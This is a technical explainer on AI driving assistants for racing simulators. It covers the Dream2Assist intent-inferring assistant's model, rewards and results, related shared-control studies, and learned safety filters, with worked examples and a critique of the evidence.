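The assistant's world model is a *recurrent state-space model*, a network that carries a memory from one step to the next. Every tenth of a second it receives an observation $x_t$, which includes the car's motion, the track ahead and the driver's commands. It then updates its state:

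$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

$$z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t), \qquad \hat{z}_t \sim p(\hat{z}_t \mid h_t)$$

The memory $h_t$ depends on the previous state and on the assistant's own last action $a_{t-1}$. The summary $z_t$ describes the present moment using the new observation, and $\hat{z}_t$ predicts that summary from memory alone. Training brings the prediction closer to the summary, so that the model can also predict what would happen next without new observations.

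The assistant's world model has separate outputs that use $h_t$ and $z_t$ to predict the observation, the reward, whether the trial will continue, and the driver's intent. The researchers know which objective they gave each synthetic driver, so they can train the intent output on the correct label. The synthetic drivers also have world models, but without an intent output.

Memory is useful because a car 20 metres behind its opponent may be following or about to overtake. If the driver has eased off each time the gap closed, following is more likely. The recurrent model also does more than classify intent. When DeCastro and colleagues trained an assistant that had no recurrent model and saw only the last 1.5 seconds, it identified intent just as accurately in training but helped drivers much less.

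The assistant's policy learns partly from imagined driving, in stretches of 15 steps, or 1.5 seconds. A second network, the *critic*, estimates the value of what would follow each stretch. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.997, so a reward ten seconds away counts for about 74% of its full value. This lets the assistant learn to set up an overtake well before the overtake brings any reward.

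The policy chooses actions based on the world model's internal state and does not take the predicted label as an input. Nobody sets a probability threshold for when it should help. The label affects the policy indirectly, by shaping what the internal state represents and by determining the reward during training.

### Training beside frozen drivers

Once the synthetic drivers are ready, the researchers freeze them and train the assistant. For each trial, they pick an objective, a saved driver with that objective, and an opponent. The driver and the assistant each issue a steering command and a combined throttle and brake command, and the simulator adds them together. The trial ends when the car collides, strays too far off the track, or reaches the finish. Training alternates between the world model and the policy.

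This arrangement partly addresses the feedback problem in which a predictor misreads the assistant's influence as the driver's intent. The world model learns from drives with the assistant on and receives the driver's commands and the assistant's as separate inputs. It can therefore learn what it means when a driver eases off while the assistant is adding throttle. But the drivers in its training data are programs that were trained to drive alone, and people may react differently to the assistant.

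The researchers describe calculating the assistant's reward from the intent it infers, even though they know the driver's true intent. When the inference is wrong, the assistant is rewarded for serving an objective the driver does not have. Using the true intent would have penalised such mistakes, and might have taught the assistant to hold back when the evidence was weak. The difference is probably small here, because the assistant nearly always inferred the intent correctly in training.

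### The reward, term by term

The assistant's reward at each step is

$$r^A_t = r^{\text{task}}_t - \lVert a^A_t \rVert_2 + \alpha_r\, \hat{r}^*_t(\hat{y}_t) - \alpha_a \lVert a^H_t + a^A_t - a^*_t(\hat{y}_t) \rVert_2$$

where $a^H_t$ is the driver's command, $a^A_t$ is the assistant's and $\hat{y}_t$ is the inferred intent. An asterisk marks the expert who shares that intent.

**Task reward.** The drivers receive the same reward. It favours safe driving to the finish and is neutral between overtaking and staying behind.

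The intervention penalty reduces the assistant's reward in proportion to the size of its command. A correction of 0.5 for one step loses as much reward as corrections of 0.05 for ten steps. A squared penalty would be only a tenth as large for the ten small corrections as for the single large one, which would encourage constant slight interference. With the proportional penalty, the assistant has less to gain from spreading its help out, so it is more likely to leave the driver alone for long stretches.

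The researchers use the world model of the expert for the inferred intent to predict the reward for the current situation and action. The assistant receives this predicted reward, multiplied by $\alpha_r$. If the inferred intent is to overtake, the assistant receives more reward when the car gains on the opponent. The expert's own reward included the task reward, so a collision probably counts against the assistant twice.

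**Closeness to the expert's action.** The last term compares the summed command with the command the expert would give. DeCastro and colleagues print it with a plus sign, which would reward the assistant for moving the car's controls away from the expert's choice. The term should have a minus sign, as above, because their text describes a reward for actions that bring an imperfect driver closer to the expert.

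The main results use $\alpha_r = 1$ and $\alpha_a = 0$, which drops this term, so its sign doesn't affect them. The variants that include the term generally made less progress, but they are harder to interpret because the paper doesn't make clear which sign the code used.

### One time step with numbers

Suppose a driver 20 metres behind an opponent commands −0.1 steering (slightly left) and 0.7 throttle. The assistant adds −0.3 steering and 0.4 throttle. The sums are −0.4 and 1.1, but the simulator limits each sum to between −1 and 1, so the car receives −0.4 steering and full throttle.

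The intervention penalty is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, although the limit on throttle reduces the actual intervention size to about 0.42.

Now suppose that the car covers 5 metres during this step while the opponent covers 4.8, and that without help the car would have covered 4.8 metres too. (A tenth of a second of extra throttle would do much less than this, but the larger figure makes the arithmetic easier to follow.) If the expert's model predicts rewards that match the formulas above, the assistant's reward depends on the inferred intent as follows:

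| | Inferred intent: overtake | Inferred intent: stay behind |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 0 | 0 |
| Intervention penalty | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Expert's predicted reward | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| Total with this help | 1.5 | 4.1 |
| Total with no help | 0 | 4.8 |

The same throttle correction earns the assistant 1.5 points if it infers that the driver wants to overtake, but loses it 0.7 points if it infers that the driver wants to stay behind. Over many trials, the policy learns to add throttle in the first case and leave the throttle unchanged in the second.

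The two columns are on different scales because only the stay-behind reward includes a term for progress itself. With these formulas, a policy could in principle score higher by making an overtaking driver look like one who is staying behind. Training the intent output on the true labels discourages this.

The closeness term would add little here. If the expert would command −0.4 steering and 0.9 throttle, the driver's command alone is 0.36 away from the expert's, and the summed command is 0.2 away. With the minus sign and $\alpha_a = 1$, the help would improve this term by 0.16.

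DeCastro and colleagues call the sum a linear blend, but it has no adjustable share of control. The assistant's command has the same range as the driver's, so either can cancel the other, although the assistant cannot turn full throttle into braking. Adding commands has the same weakness as averaging them, since a driver steering left and an assistant steering right can cancel each other out.

### Labels, lists and experts

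Labeling takes no extra work when the drivers are synthetic, because the researchers chose the objectives. Researchers have to ask real drivers what their objectives were, and the answers may not be balanced. The study of 48 people had only 65 trials in which drivers said they had not tried to overtake, so it provides few examples of staying behind.

A label is also narrower than its name suggests. "Stay behind" here means staying about 50 metres behind, but a driver might prefer to follow at 10 metres, in the opponent's slipstream, while waiting for a chance to pass. The assistant could identify this driver's intent correctly and still keep them farther back than they want.

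Each assistant is also trained for only two objectives. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), a paper on assistive robot arms, calls the choice of goals critical. For example, a racing driver who has damaged a tyre and wants to drive back carefully is neither overtaking nor following in the sense the assistants were trained for. Dream2Assist has no equivalent of the check by Zurek and colleagues that returns control to the user when no listed goal explains their behaviour.

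Adding an objective takes considerable work because the researchers would have to write a reward for it, train a new group of drivers up to expert level, and retrain the assistant with the enlarged group. DeCastro and colleagues list the reliance on an expert's reward predictions as a limitation. In this simulator they could have calculated the rewards directly instead, since they wrote the formulas. For real drivers' preferences, there may be neither a formula nor an expert model.

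Nguyen and colleagues have a vision-language model describe the driver's intent in words instead of choosing from a fixed list. Conventional planning software then carries out the chosen manoeuvre, such as a lane change, so no intent needs its own expert. This approach suits slower decisions better than racing, because the model works from images half a second apart and chooses whole manoeuvres, whereas Dream2Assist adjusts the steering and pedals ten times a second.

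As another simplification, each synthetic driver keeps one intent for a whole training trial. No driver in the training data gives up on an overtake, so nothing trains the world model to discount old evidence. When the researchers swapped in a driver with the opposite objective partway through a trial, the intent estimate took four to eight seconds to recover. At 50 metres per second, the car covers 200 to 400 metres in that time. Training on trials that include such switches would be the obvious remedy, and DeCastro and colleagues say their formulation allows for changing intents.

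### Learning without labelled intents

In *Diffusion-SAFE*, Fan and Kennedy (2025) train a driving assistant from demonstrations, without intent labels or a reward. They use *diffusion models*, which learn to turn random noise into realistic data in small steps, and here the data are short sequences of steering and pedal commands.

One model learns from drives by people of varied skill, including drives with crashes, and predicts what the driver will do over the next three seconds. The system draws 15 predictions, and the car may pass an obstacle on the left in some and on the right in others, so nobody has to list the options in advance. It runs each prediction through a simple model of the car and checks the resulting path against a map. If more than half of the paths leave the drivable area, the system steps in.

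A second model, trained only on clean drives, then takes over gradually. The system adds noise to the driver's predicted plan and uses this model to turn the result back into a realistic plan, while a safety term pushes the plan away from obstacles and track edges. The more noise the system adds, the less the new plan reflects what the driver wanted. The noise starts at 30% of the maximum and rises to 100%, where the system drives alone.

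In simulation, the car stayed within the drivable area throughout 93% of these handovers, compared with 76% when the researchers simply blended the two sets of commands. On a small real race car, the figure was 87%. But a handover counts as a success if the car stays on the track, even if the driver wanted something else. The system also intervenes only when there is danger, and it eventually overrides the driver, whereas Dream2Assist can help with an overtake that is going safely but slowly. The handover system needs a map of the track, and it sometimes reacted too late on sharp bends.

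*Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (Sha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a method closer to Dream2Assist's. Its assistant adds a learned correction to a person's commands to a robot arm, but it does not infer a goal and does not need an expert. It trains with a stand-in for the human operator instead of half-trained drivers. The stand-in is built from less than five minutes of real human operation. It finds recorded commands similar to the current one and replays what the person did next.

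Sixteen people then used the real arm to mesh gears, insert pegs or thread nuts. The assistant raised success rates, by up to 30% for nut threading. In simulated nut threading, the assistant helped much more when paired with the stand-in it had trained with, raising average task completion from 16% to 81%. When paired with a neural network that imitated human operators, it raised completion from 3% to only 21%. An assistant trained with half-trained racing networks might similarly lose much of its benefit with people.

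Sha and colleagues can do without intent labels partly because everyone in these tasks wants the same outcome. A meshed gear is a success whoever is operating the arm, so the same reward works for every operator. Drivers don't share a measure of success in this way, because some want to overtake and others want to stay behind. *To the Noise and Back* (2023) describes what can go wrong in a task where a simulated user wants to push a block into a green zone. The assistant had learned from examples that ended in either a green or a red zone and did not know which one the user wanted, so it could push the block into the red one.

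*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) instead rewards the assistant for increasing the person's influence over what happens next. A racing version might keep the car where the driver could still either overtake or follow. That would be useful before the driver has decided, but perhaps less useful to a driver who has chosen to overtake and lacks the skill to do it.

Sha and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes people behave the same way with help as without it. Dream2Assist's training relies on a similar assumption. Its synthetic drivers are frozen, so the assistant never trains with drivers who come to rely on it or resist it.

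## Measuring an intent-inferring assistant against unassisted drivers

DeCastro and colleagues tested Dream2Assist by comparing how frozen synthetic drivers performed with and without it. The drivers usually got further along the track with it, but the effects on collisions and on the drivers' own objectives were mixed. It is unclear how much of the extra distance came from inferring intent. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of the assistant with human drivers.

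### The track and the drivers

The tests ran in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, on two parts of a model of Thunderhill Raceway in California. One is a flat 370-metre straight with a concrete wall along the right side. The other, the hairpin section, is 960 metres long and has several sharp turns and hills, so a driver who goes too fast spins or crashes. The opponent car replays a recorded human drive and never reacts to the other car.

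For each objective, the researchers chose five imperfect drivers of varying ability from the same groups that the assistant had trained with. The results therefore show how well the assistant helps familiar partners, and it might help an unfamiliar driver with different habits less.

Because a collision ends the trial, a change of −0.2 in collisions means that 20 fewer trials in every 100 ended in a crash. It also means that a driver who avoids an early crash makes more progress along the track, even without driving any faster.

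### Eight comparisons with unassisted driving

The table shows the mean change when Dream2Assist was added, with the standard deviation after the ± sign. The last column is the average size of the assistant's own command.

| Section | Driver's objective | Progress (m) | Return | Collisions per trial | Assistant's command |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hairpin | Overtake | +71.8 ± 43.9 | −1.2 ± 3.3 | −0.2 ± 0.2 | 0.7 |
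| Hairpin | Stay behind | +60.5 ± 49.7 | +0.8 ± 0.4 | +0.1 ± 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Hairpin | Keep left | +54.8 ± 60.4 | +1.4 ± 5.2 | 0.0 ± 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Hairpin | Keep right | +27.2 ± 23.1 | +2.2 ± 2.3 | −0.2 ± 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Straight | Overtake | +6.0 ± 9.1 | −0.4 ± 1.4 | −0.1 ± 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Straight | Stay behind | +57.8 ± 36.4 | −0.1 ± 0.2 | +0.1 ± 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Straight | Keep left | +5.0 ± 5.0 | +0.1 ± 0.5 | 0.0 ± 0.1 | 0.6 |
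| Straight | Keep right | −1.1 ± 31.9 | −2.8 ± 2.4 | +0.2 ± 0.2 | 0.8 |

Progress rose in seven of the eight comparisons. The largest gain, 71.8 metres for overtaking drivers in the hairpin section, is about 7.5% of that section's length. Return rose in four comparisons and fell in the other four. Collisions fell in three, stayed the same in two and rose in three.

The returns must be on a different scale from the published reward formulas, which give an overtaking driver 10 points for every metre gained on the opponent. Under those formulas, a change of −1.2 would amount to 12 centimetres. The sign of a change in return is therefore informative, but its size is hard to interpret.

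Drivers in the first row went further and crashed less often, yet their return fell slightly. This may be because an overtaking driver scores by gaining on the opponent. A slow driver who survives keeps losing ground until the finish, and can lose more than one whose trial ends in an early crash.

The worst row is for drivers who keep right on the straight, and the concrete wall on that side may explain why. These drivers want to be in the gap between the opponent and the wall, so an assistant that helps them get there also puts them in the riskiest part of the track.

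The assistant's commands were large, although the drivers it was helping were often poor. The commands averaged 0.8 in size, which is equivalent to holding roughly half steering and 60% throttle for the whole trial. The maximum is √2, or about 1.41, for full steering together with full throttle or full braking.

### How firm the gains are

With only five drivers, a mean change must exceed about 1.24 standard deviations to be distinguishable from zero at the usual 5% level. Of the eight changes in progress, those for overtaking drivers in the hairpin section and stay-behind drivers on the straight pass this check. One change in return also passes, for stay-behind drivers in the hairpin section. Chance alone would produce about one such result among the sixteen changes in progress and return. None of the changes in collisions passes, though they are rounded to one decimal place, which is too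 coarse to check them properly.

Even this check is generous, because it treats the five drivers as independent, and saved copies of partly trained programs probably share habits.

DeCastro and colleagues summarise the results more favourably in their abstract, reporting that driver and assistant together outperform the synthetic drivers alone while satisfying the driver's objective. The progress figures mostly support the claim of better performance, but return, which measures how well the driver's objective is satisfied, fell as often as it rose.

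They also report that in the hairpin section the assistant significantly improved results for drivers who overtake and drivers who stay behind, without increasing collisions. Collisions did not increase on average across the two groups, but overtaking drivers crashed less with the assistant and stay-behind drivers crashed more. For drivers with a preferred side, they report fewer collisions in the hairpin section, but the table shows a fall only for those who keep right.

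The claim in their appendix is more cautious. The appendix lists improvements over unassisted driving in 10 categories for the overtake and stay-behind drivers and 8 for the left and right drivers. Those totals match the tables if average speed counts as a fourth measure, for 18 improvements out of 32. Counting higher speed as an improvement is questionable for a driver who wants to stay behind.

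The tables give only changes, so the harm is hard to judge. An increase of 0.1 would double the crash rate of stay-behind drivers if they crashed in 10% of unassisted trials, but it would matter much less if they crashed in 60%.

### What intent inference contributed

The main comparison is with Dreamer, an assistant with a similar recurrent world model but no intent output and no reward for serving the driver's objective. Dreamer intervened much less, with average commands of 0.1 to 0.2. Dream2Assist produced more progress in six of the eight comparisons, the same in one and less in one. Each assistant had the higher return in four.

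Dream2Assist's clearest advantage was in the hairpin section, with drivers who keep left or right. Dreamer lowered the left drivers' returns by 2.0 and the right drivers' by 1.3, whereas Dream2Assist raised them by 1.4 and 2.2. Intent should matter most here, since pushing a driver towards the wrong side of an opponent is worse than not helping. The spreads are wide here too, especially for the left drivers.

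But Dreamer neither infers the driver's intent nor is rewarded for serving it, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of these two differences. The difference in reward alone could explain much of the extra progress. Dreamer's reward includes a bonus for finishing but nothing for each metre covered on the way. Dream2Assist also receives the expert's predicted reward, which favours progress at every step for stay-behind drivers and gains on the opponent for overtaking drivers.

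Results from one variant of Dream2Assist support this suspicion. The variant kept the intent inference but replaced the expert's predicted reward with the term for closeness to the expert's action. In the hairpin section, its stay-behind drivers lost 281.9 metres compared with driving alone, and its keep-right drivers lost 179.9 metres. DeCastro and colleagues think the variant failed because it lost the frequent reward for progress. The closeness term, whose sign is uncertain, may also have contributed.

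Another variant used both reward terms. Collisions fell in six of its eight comparisons, compared with three for the main version, but progress rose in only five. The main version's reward therefore seems to have favoured distance over avoiding crashes.

Recognising intent was not enough on its own. The assistant without a recurrent world model had an *F1 score* of 98% on the training data, where 100% is perfect. The score combines how often the assistant is correct when it predicts an intent with the share of drivers with that intent whom it identifies. Yet it often steered drivers off the track, ending their trials early. The researchers suggest that it may have been poor at anticipating when rewards would come, because overtaking and staying behind reward opposite behaviour and it had not been trained to predict reward.

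Dream2Assist also did not help drivers most where it inferred their intent most accurately. Its F1 score was highest, at 100%, for overtaking and stay-behind drivers on the straight, where return fell slightly for both groups. It was lowest, at 95%, for left and right drivers in the hairpin section, where return rose for both. With scores this high, its remaining failures probably come less from misreading the driver than from choosing the wrong help.

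The third assistant in the comparison, Dreamer-AIL, learned to correct drivers by imitating recorded human driving. With drivers who keep left on the straight, it cut collisions by 0.5 per trial but reduced progress by 134.4 metres, more than a third of the section. Its average command on the straight was 1.4, nearly the largest possible, so it was opposing the driver at full strength almost all the time.

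A cleaner experiment would keep the world model, the size of the interventions and the general reward for progress the same, and vary only what the assistant knows about intent:

| Assistant | Information about intent | What the comparison would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Intent-blind | None | How much general driving help achieves |
| Inferring | Its own estimate | What inference adds to general help |
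| Fully informed | The driver's true objective | How much errors of inference cost |
| Misinformed | The opposite objective | How harmful a wrong guess is |

If the inferring assistant did little better than the intent-blind one, a designer could leave out intent inference and avoid its failures. If the misinformed assistant did much worse than the intent-blind one, that would be a reason for an assistant to hold back whenever its estimate of the driver's intent is uncertain.

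### Drivers who need little help

The main results cover only imperfect drivers. DeCastro and colleagues also tested near-perfect drivers in the hairpin section. Those trying to overtake did worse on progress, return, collisions and speed with the assistant. Those trying to stay behind generally improved slightly on every measure except collisions.

The penalty on interventions should have trained the assistant to leave good drivers alone, but evidently did not do so reliably. Dreamer suited skilled drivers better because it intervened so little. A designer could try to combine the two approaches by estimating the driver's skill as well as their intent, and reducing help for drivers who rarely need it. That estimate would sometimes be wrong. For example, a skilled driver who is tired may need more help than their record suggests.

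The average benefit therefore depends on who is driving. The five imperfect drivers in each group were chosen because they had room to improve, so their average gain does not predict how much a typical racing driver, or a typical member of the public in a simulator, would gain.

### When the driver changes objective

The researchers ran 50 trials in each direction of the test in which a driver with the opposite objective takes over partway through. In two example trials, the intent estimate was over 90% accurate before the swap. Its accuracy then dropped sharply and took four to eight seconds to return to about 90%.

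Even at 40 metres per second, the car would cover up to 320 metres in that time, which is a third of the hairpin section or most of the straight. A driver who gives up on an overtake usually needs to slow down within a second or two, so the assistant would still be helping with the overtake when the driver needed to slow down.

Dream2Assist still did better than Dreamer in these trials. When drivers switched from staying behind to overtaking, it reduced collisions and increased progress. When they switched the other way, it mainly increased progress.

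These benefits may have little to do with recognising the new objective. The replacement driver is suddenly in a situation unlike any in its training and often spins or crashes, so an assistant that is good at recovering control will help whatever the driver's objective is. The comparison covered collisions, speed, progress and the size of interventions, but not return under the new objective, so the results don't show whether the assistant helped drivers pursue it.

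A person changing their mind also behaves differently from a program that is instantly swapped for another. They may first hesitate, ease off the throttle or check a mirror. Those cues could make the change easier to detect, or the hesitation could make it harder.

### What a test with people would need

Participants in the 48-person study that shaped the synthetic drivers drove without the assistant, so the results are useful for planning a test of it. After warming up, each participant drove three trials on the straight and eight in the hairpin section. They collided in 48.66% of trials and spun out at least once in 8.36%.

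Participants also completed an overtake without a collision or spin in 69.93% of trials. This percentage and the collision figure add up to more than 100, so at least 18.6% of trials must have included both a clean overtake and a collision at some other point, unless the two figures are based on different definitions. Trials with people therefore probably continued after a collision, unlike trials with synthetic drivers, which end at the first one.

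Suppose that researchers want to know whether the assistant reduces the share of trials with a collision. If $p_1$ is the unassisted rate and $p_2$ is the assisted rate, the number of independent trials needed in each group is approximately

$$n = \frac{7.85\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size (80% *power*), with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. Halving the rate from 48.66% to 24.33% gives

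$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.250 + 0.184)}{0.2433^2} \approx 58$$

A slightly more exact formula raises this to about 60. Smaller effects need far more trials:

| Effect of the assistant | Collision rate with help | Independent trials per group |
|---|---|---|
| Halves the rate | 24.3% | about 60 |
| Lowers it by 20 percentage points | 28.7% | about 90 |
| Raises it by 10 percentage points | 58.7% | about 390 |
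| Lowers it by a tenth | 43.8% | about 1,600 |

The middle two rows match the changes for overtaking and stay-behind drivers in the hairpin section. A test just large enough to detect the benefit to overtaking drivers would probably miss the harm to stay-behind drivers.

Repeated trials by the same person are not independent, because a careless driver tends to crash repeatedly. Researchers can allow for this by multiplying the required number of trials by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of trials per person and $\rho$ measures how similar one person's trials are. With 11 trials each and an assumed $\rho$ of 0.2, the multiplier is 3. Detecting a halving of the crash rate would then take about 180 trials per group, or 17 people, and detecting a cut of a tenth would take about 4,800 trials per group, or roughly 440 people.

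Having each person drive both with and without help, in varied order, could reduce these numbers, since each driver would serve as their own comparison.

Researchers would also have to assign objectives. In the 48-person study, drivers reported not trying to overtake in only 11% of trials, so collecting 390 such trials per group without assigning objectives would take more than 7,000 trials in total. Telling drivers to stay behind would avoid this, but they may abandon an assigned objective more readily than one they chose. Asking them afterwards what they had been trying to do would show how often they abandoned it.

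Besides collisions, the test should measure progress and how well drivers met the assigned objective. It should report results for skilled and unskilled drivers separately, because an average could hide the kind of harm seen with near-perfect synthetic drivers.

### Tests with people so far

DeCastro and colleagues say they intend to test Dream2Assist with human drivers. Researchers have tested related systems with people, but none of those tests measures quite the same thing.

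The earlier work closest in design is *Follow My Lead* (Weiss and Gerdes, 2023), which demonstrated a system that infers whether the driver wants to follow or pass another vehicle. The driver sat in a real car on an open area of tarmac at Thunderhill, the raceway that Dream2Assist's simulator reproduces, while a display added virtual traffic.

The system plans each available manoeuvre several moments ahead and compares the plans with the driver's steering and pedal inputs. It chooses the plan that matches best, with a penalty for switching too quickly. In one run, the driver approached a slow vehicle, kept accelerating and turned the wheel left a couple of times. The system resisted the steering and tried to keep the car in its lane until it recognised the attempt to pass, about seven seconds after it had started following.

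The driver used the indicator before the next attempt, and the system then accepted the change with much smaller movements of the wheel and pedals. A clear signal can replace several seconds of inference if the driver remembers to give it. Weiss and Gerdes wanted to show that the system worked and did not compare it with unassisted driving.

*Evaluating Shared Control in Real-World Conditions* (2026) also tested people in a real vehicle. Its system reduced the risk of leaving the lane, but the level of help changed based on driver monitoring, and the system did not have to choose between manoeuvres the driver might want.

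*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulator study of 24 drivers overtaking. The automation followed a recorded path and did not infer intent. Drivers felt less understood the more their force on the steering wheel conflicted with the automation's. Afterwards, they said they felt less in control when the automation's intentions didn't match their own, but that subtle guidance in line with their intentions helped.

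The study included a manual trial but can't show whether assistance improved driving. Everyone drove manually first, so practice would favour the eight trials with automation. In each of those trials, the researchers also made the automation steer towards a motorcyclist, and the driver had to prevent the crash. George and colleagues describe the results as preliminary evidence for their method of evaluation.

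*Proximal State Nudging* (2026) tested people in CARLA racing and parking tasks, mainly to study how assistance affects learning. A racing-simulator study by Oh and colleagues compared assisted and unassisted people, but it used a safety filter that does not need to infer a racing objective.

The best recent evidence directly comparing goal inference with no help comes from robot arms. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, 12 people used a new goal-inferring assistant, two existing ones and direct control. Eleven preferred the new assistant, and one preferred direct control. Users rated the new assistant about as intuitive as direct control and more intuitive than the two existing assistants. They complained that one existing assistant often resisted their inputs and that the other kept interrupting because it had predicted the wrong goal.

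## Correcting unsafe actions without inferring intent

An assistant that predicts the wrong goal can be worse than no assistant. A safety filter avoids this risk because it doesn't need a list of goals or an estimate of what the driver wants. It passes the driver's action through if the car will stay safe, and otherwise changes it. But a designer has to define what counts as unsafe, and the filter helps only by correcting unsafe actions.

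In *Minimal Intervention Shared Control with Guaranteed Safety under Non-Convex Constraints* (2025), Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues argue for correcting unsafe actions without inferring intent, partly because users often feel a loss of control when a system enforces the strategy it has inferred. They tested their filter with 66 people in a simulated non-driving task and reported lower workload, more trust and better performance.

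### Safety margins and safety values

The designer starts with a *failure set*, which contains every state the car must avoid. In the racing filter that Oh and colleagues built at Princeton University with Toyota Research Institute, the car has failed if it is off the track or touching another car. The *safety margin* $g(x)$ of a state $x$ is the distance to the track edge or to the nearest opponent, whichever is smaller. It is negative inside the failure set.

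The margin alone gives too little warning, because a car takes time to stop. Suppose a car is travelling at 40 metres per second towards a barrier 100 metres away, and full braking slows it by 10 metres per second every second. The car needs 80 metres to stop, so if the driver brakes fully now, it will stop 20 metres short of the barrier. Its margin is 100 metres, but its *safety value* is only 20. If the barrier were 70 metres away, the margin would still look comfortable, but the safety value would be −10 and braking could not prevent the crash.

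The safety value $V(x)$ is the smallest margin the car will ever have from this state onwards if every later action is the safest one available. $Q(x,u)$ is the same quantity when the car first receives a particular action $u$:

$$Q(x,u) = \min\{\,g(x),\; V(f(x,u))\,\}, \qquad V(x) = \max_u Q(x,u)$$

Here $f(x,u)$ is the state that follows action $u$. In ordinary reinforcement learning, value is a sum of rewards, so a long clean drive can offset a crash at the end. A safety value depends only on the worst moment, so a crash counts in full however safe the rest of the drive is.

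### Last-resort and human-centred filters

A *last-resort filter* uses the safety value as a switch:

$$u = \begin{cases} u_{\text{driver}} & \text{if } V(x) > 0 \\ \arg\max_{u'} Q(x,u') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The driver can take any action until $V$ falls to 0, when only the safest action can keep the car safe. The filter then overrides the driver and takes that action, without considering what the driver was doing.

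The *human-centred filter* that Oh and colleagues propose instead looks for the smallest sufficient correction:

$$u = \arg\min_{u'} \lVert u_{\text{driver}} - u' \rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad Q(x,u') \ge \gamma V(x)$$

The parameter $\gamma$, which is at least 0 and less than 1, sets how much of its safety value the car must keep from one time step to the next.

In an invented example, a single pedal control $u$ runs from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full throttle), and $Q = 2 - 0.5\,|u + 0.5|$. The safest action is half braking, at $u = -0.5$, so $V = 2$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the filter requires a $Q$ of at least 1.8, but a driver at half throttle, $u = 0.5$, has a $Q$ of only 1.5. Actions from −0.9 to −0.1 meet the requirement. The filter chooses the one closest to the driver's, −0.1, so the car brakes very lightly. The last-resort filter would do nothing, because $V$ is well above 0.

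Suppose the driver keeps the pedal at half throttle while $V$ falls, and $Q$ is still given by $V - 0.5\,|u + 0.5|$. The table shows what the car receives.

| Safety value V | Human-centred, γ = 0.7 | Human-centred, γ = 0.9 | Last-resort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | −0.38 | −0.46 | 0.5 |
| 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The human-centred filter tightens gradually until it gives the same command as the last-resort filter. A higher $\gamma$ makes it act sooner and change more of what the driver does. With $\gamma = 0.7$, the value Oh and colleagues used with people, it would not have intervened in the first row.

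The fourth row shows a weakness in this form of last-resort filter. When $V$ is 0.2, half throttle has a $Q$ of −0.3, so a single step at that setting would leave the car beyond saving, but the filter allows it because $V$ is still positive. The version in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) would block that action because it checks the safety value after the driver's action instead of before it.

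The human-centred filter's lead over the last-resort filter depends on how often it updates. In the barrier example, a driver holding a steady 40 metres per second loses 1.33 metres of safety value at each step if the filter runs 30 times a second. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the filter starts correcting once $V$ is below about 13 metres, a third of a second before the last-resort filter would act. With $\gamma = 0.7$, the lead is only about a tenth of a second. That is long enough for the correction to ramp up quickly instead of overriding the driver suddenly, but hardly long enough for the driver to notice and respond.

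As long as $V$ is nonnegative, the human-centred filter has an action to choose, since the safest action has $Q = V$, which is at least $\gamma V$. The chosen action also keeps the next safety value nonnegative, so the same argument applies at every later step.

The argument fails when $V$ is negative. If $V = -1$ and $\gamma = 0.7$, the filter requires a $Q$ of at least −0.7, but the best available action gives only −1. *FAITH* (2026) lists as one limit of such filters that they don't identify the least harmful action when no action satisfies the constraint. A designer has to add a separate rule for this case, such as using the safest available action.

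### Learning the safety values

Engineers can write a safety function by hand, but Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026) note in *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* that standard filters based on such functions use only the present state, so they can intervene abruptly or too late. Safety values account for future states by definition, but exact methods can calculate them for at most about six continuous variables, and Oh and colleagues use 133 numbers to describe the racing situation.

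They therefore trained a neural network to estimate $Q$ from trial and error in Assetto Corsa, a realistic racing simulator. Training took more than three weeks and 12.8 million steps. The network would learn little about danger from a car that started each episode at a standstill, so a warm-up program first brought the car up to speed, and random or deliberately bad inputs then pushed it towards unsafe situations. In some episodes the throttle stayed fully open during this phase, because people often miss their braking points. The filter doesn't model what drivers want, but its training reflects assumptions about the mistakes they make.

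The learned $Q$ is an estimate, so the guarantee holds only where the estimate is accurate. In *AI Co-Drivers Shouldn't Drive You Off the Track*, an article on Princeton's AI blog, d'Oleire Uquillas writes that the filter lets a driver skim the edge "but never cross it". Oh and colleagues more cautiously claim an extremely high success rate in practice.

Because of errors in the network, safety was unsatisfactory when the researchers searched the whole range of possible actions for the acceptable one nearest the driver's. So the filter instead tests 2,000 candidates on the straight line between the driver's action and the action of a learned fallback policy, which is trained to be as safe as possible. It picks the acceptable candidate nearest the driver's action, in effect blending the two commands with the smallest share of the fallback that passes the test.

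This shortcut can accidentally bring intent back in. Suppose there is an obstacle ahead and steering is safe below −0.4 (left) or above 0.4 (right). The driver steers right at 0.3, which isn't quite enough, and the fallback would go left at −0.6. The nearest safe action is 0.4, a small extra turn in the direction the driver has chosen. But the line from 0.3 to −0.6 doesn't include 0.4, and the first safe point on it is −0.4, so the filter would send the car left around the obstacle.

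Chaubey and colleagues' filter handles this case better because it represents the safe regions on each side of an obstacle separately and lets the user switch between them. But its guarantee applies to systems with linear dynamics and bounded disturbances, and a car's dynamics are far from linear near the limit of its grip.

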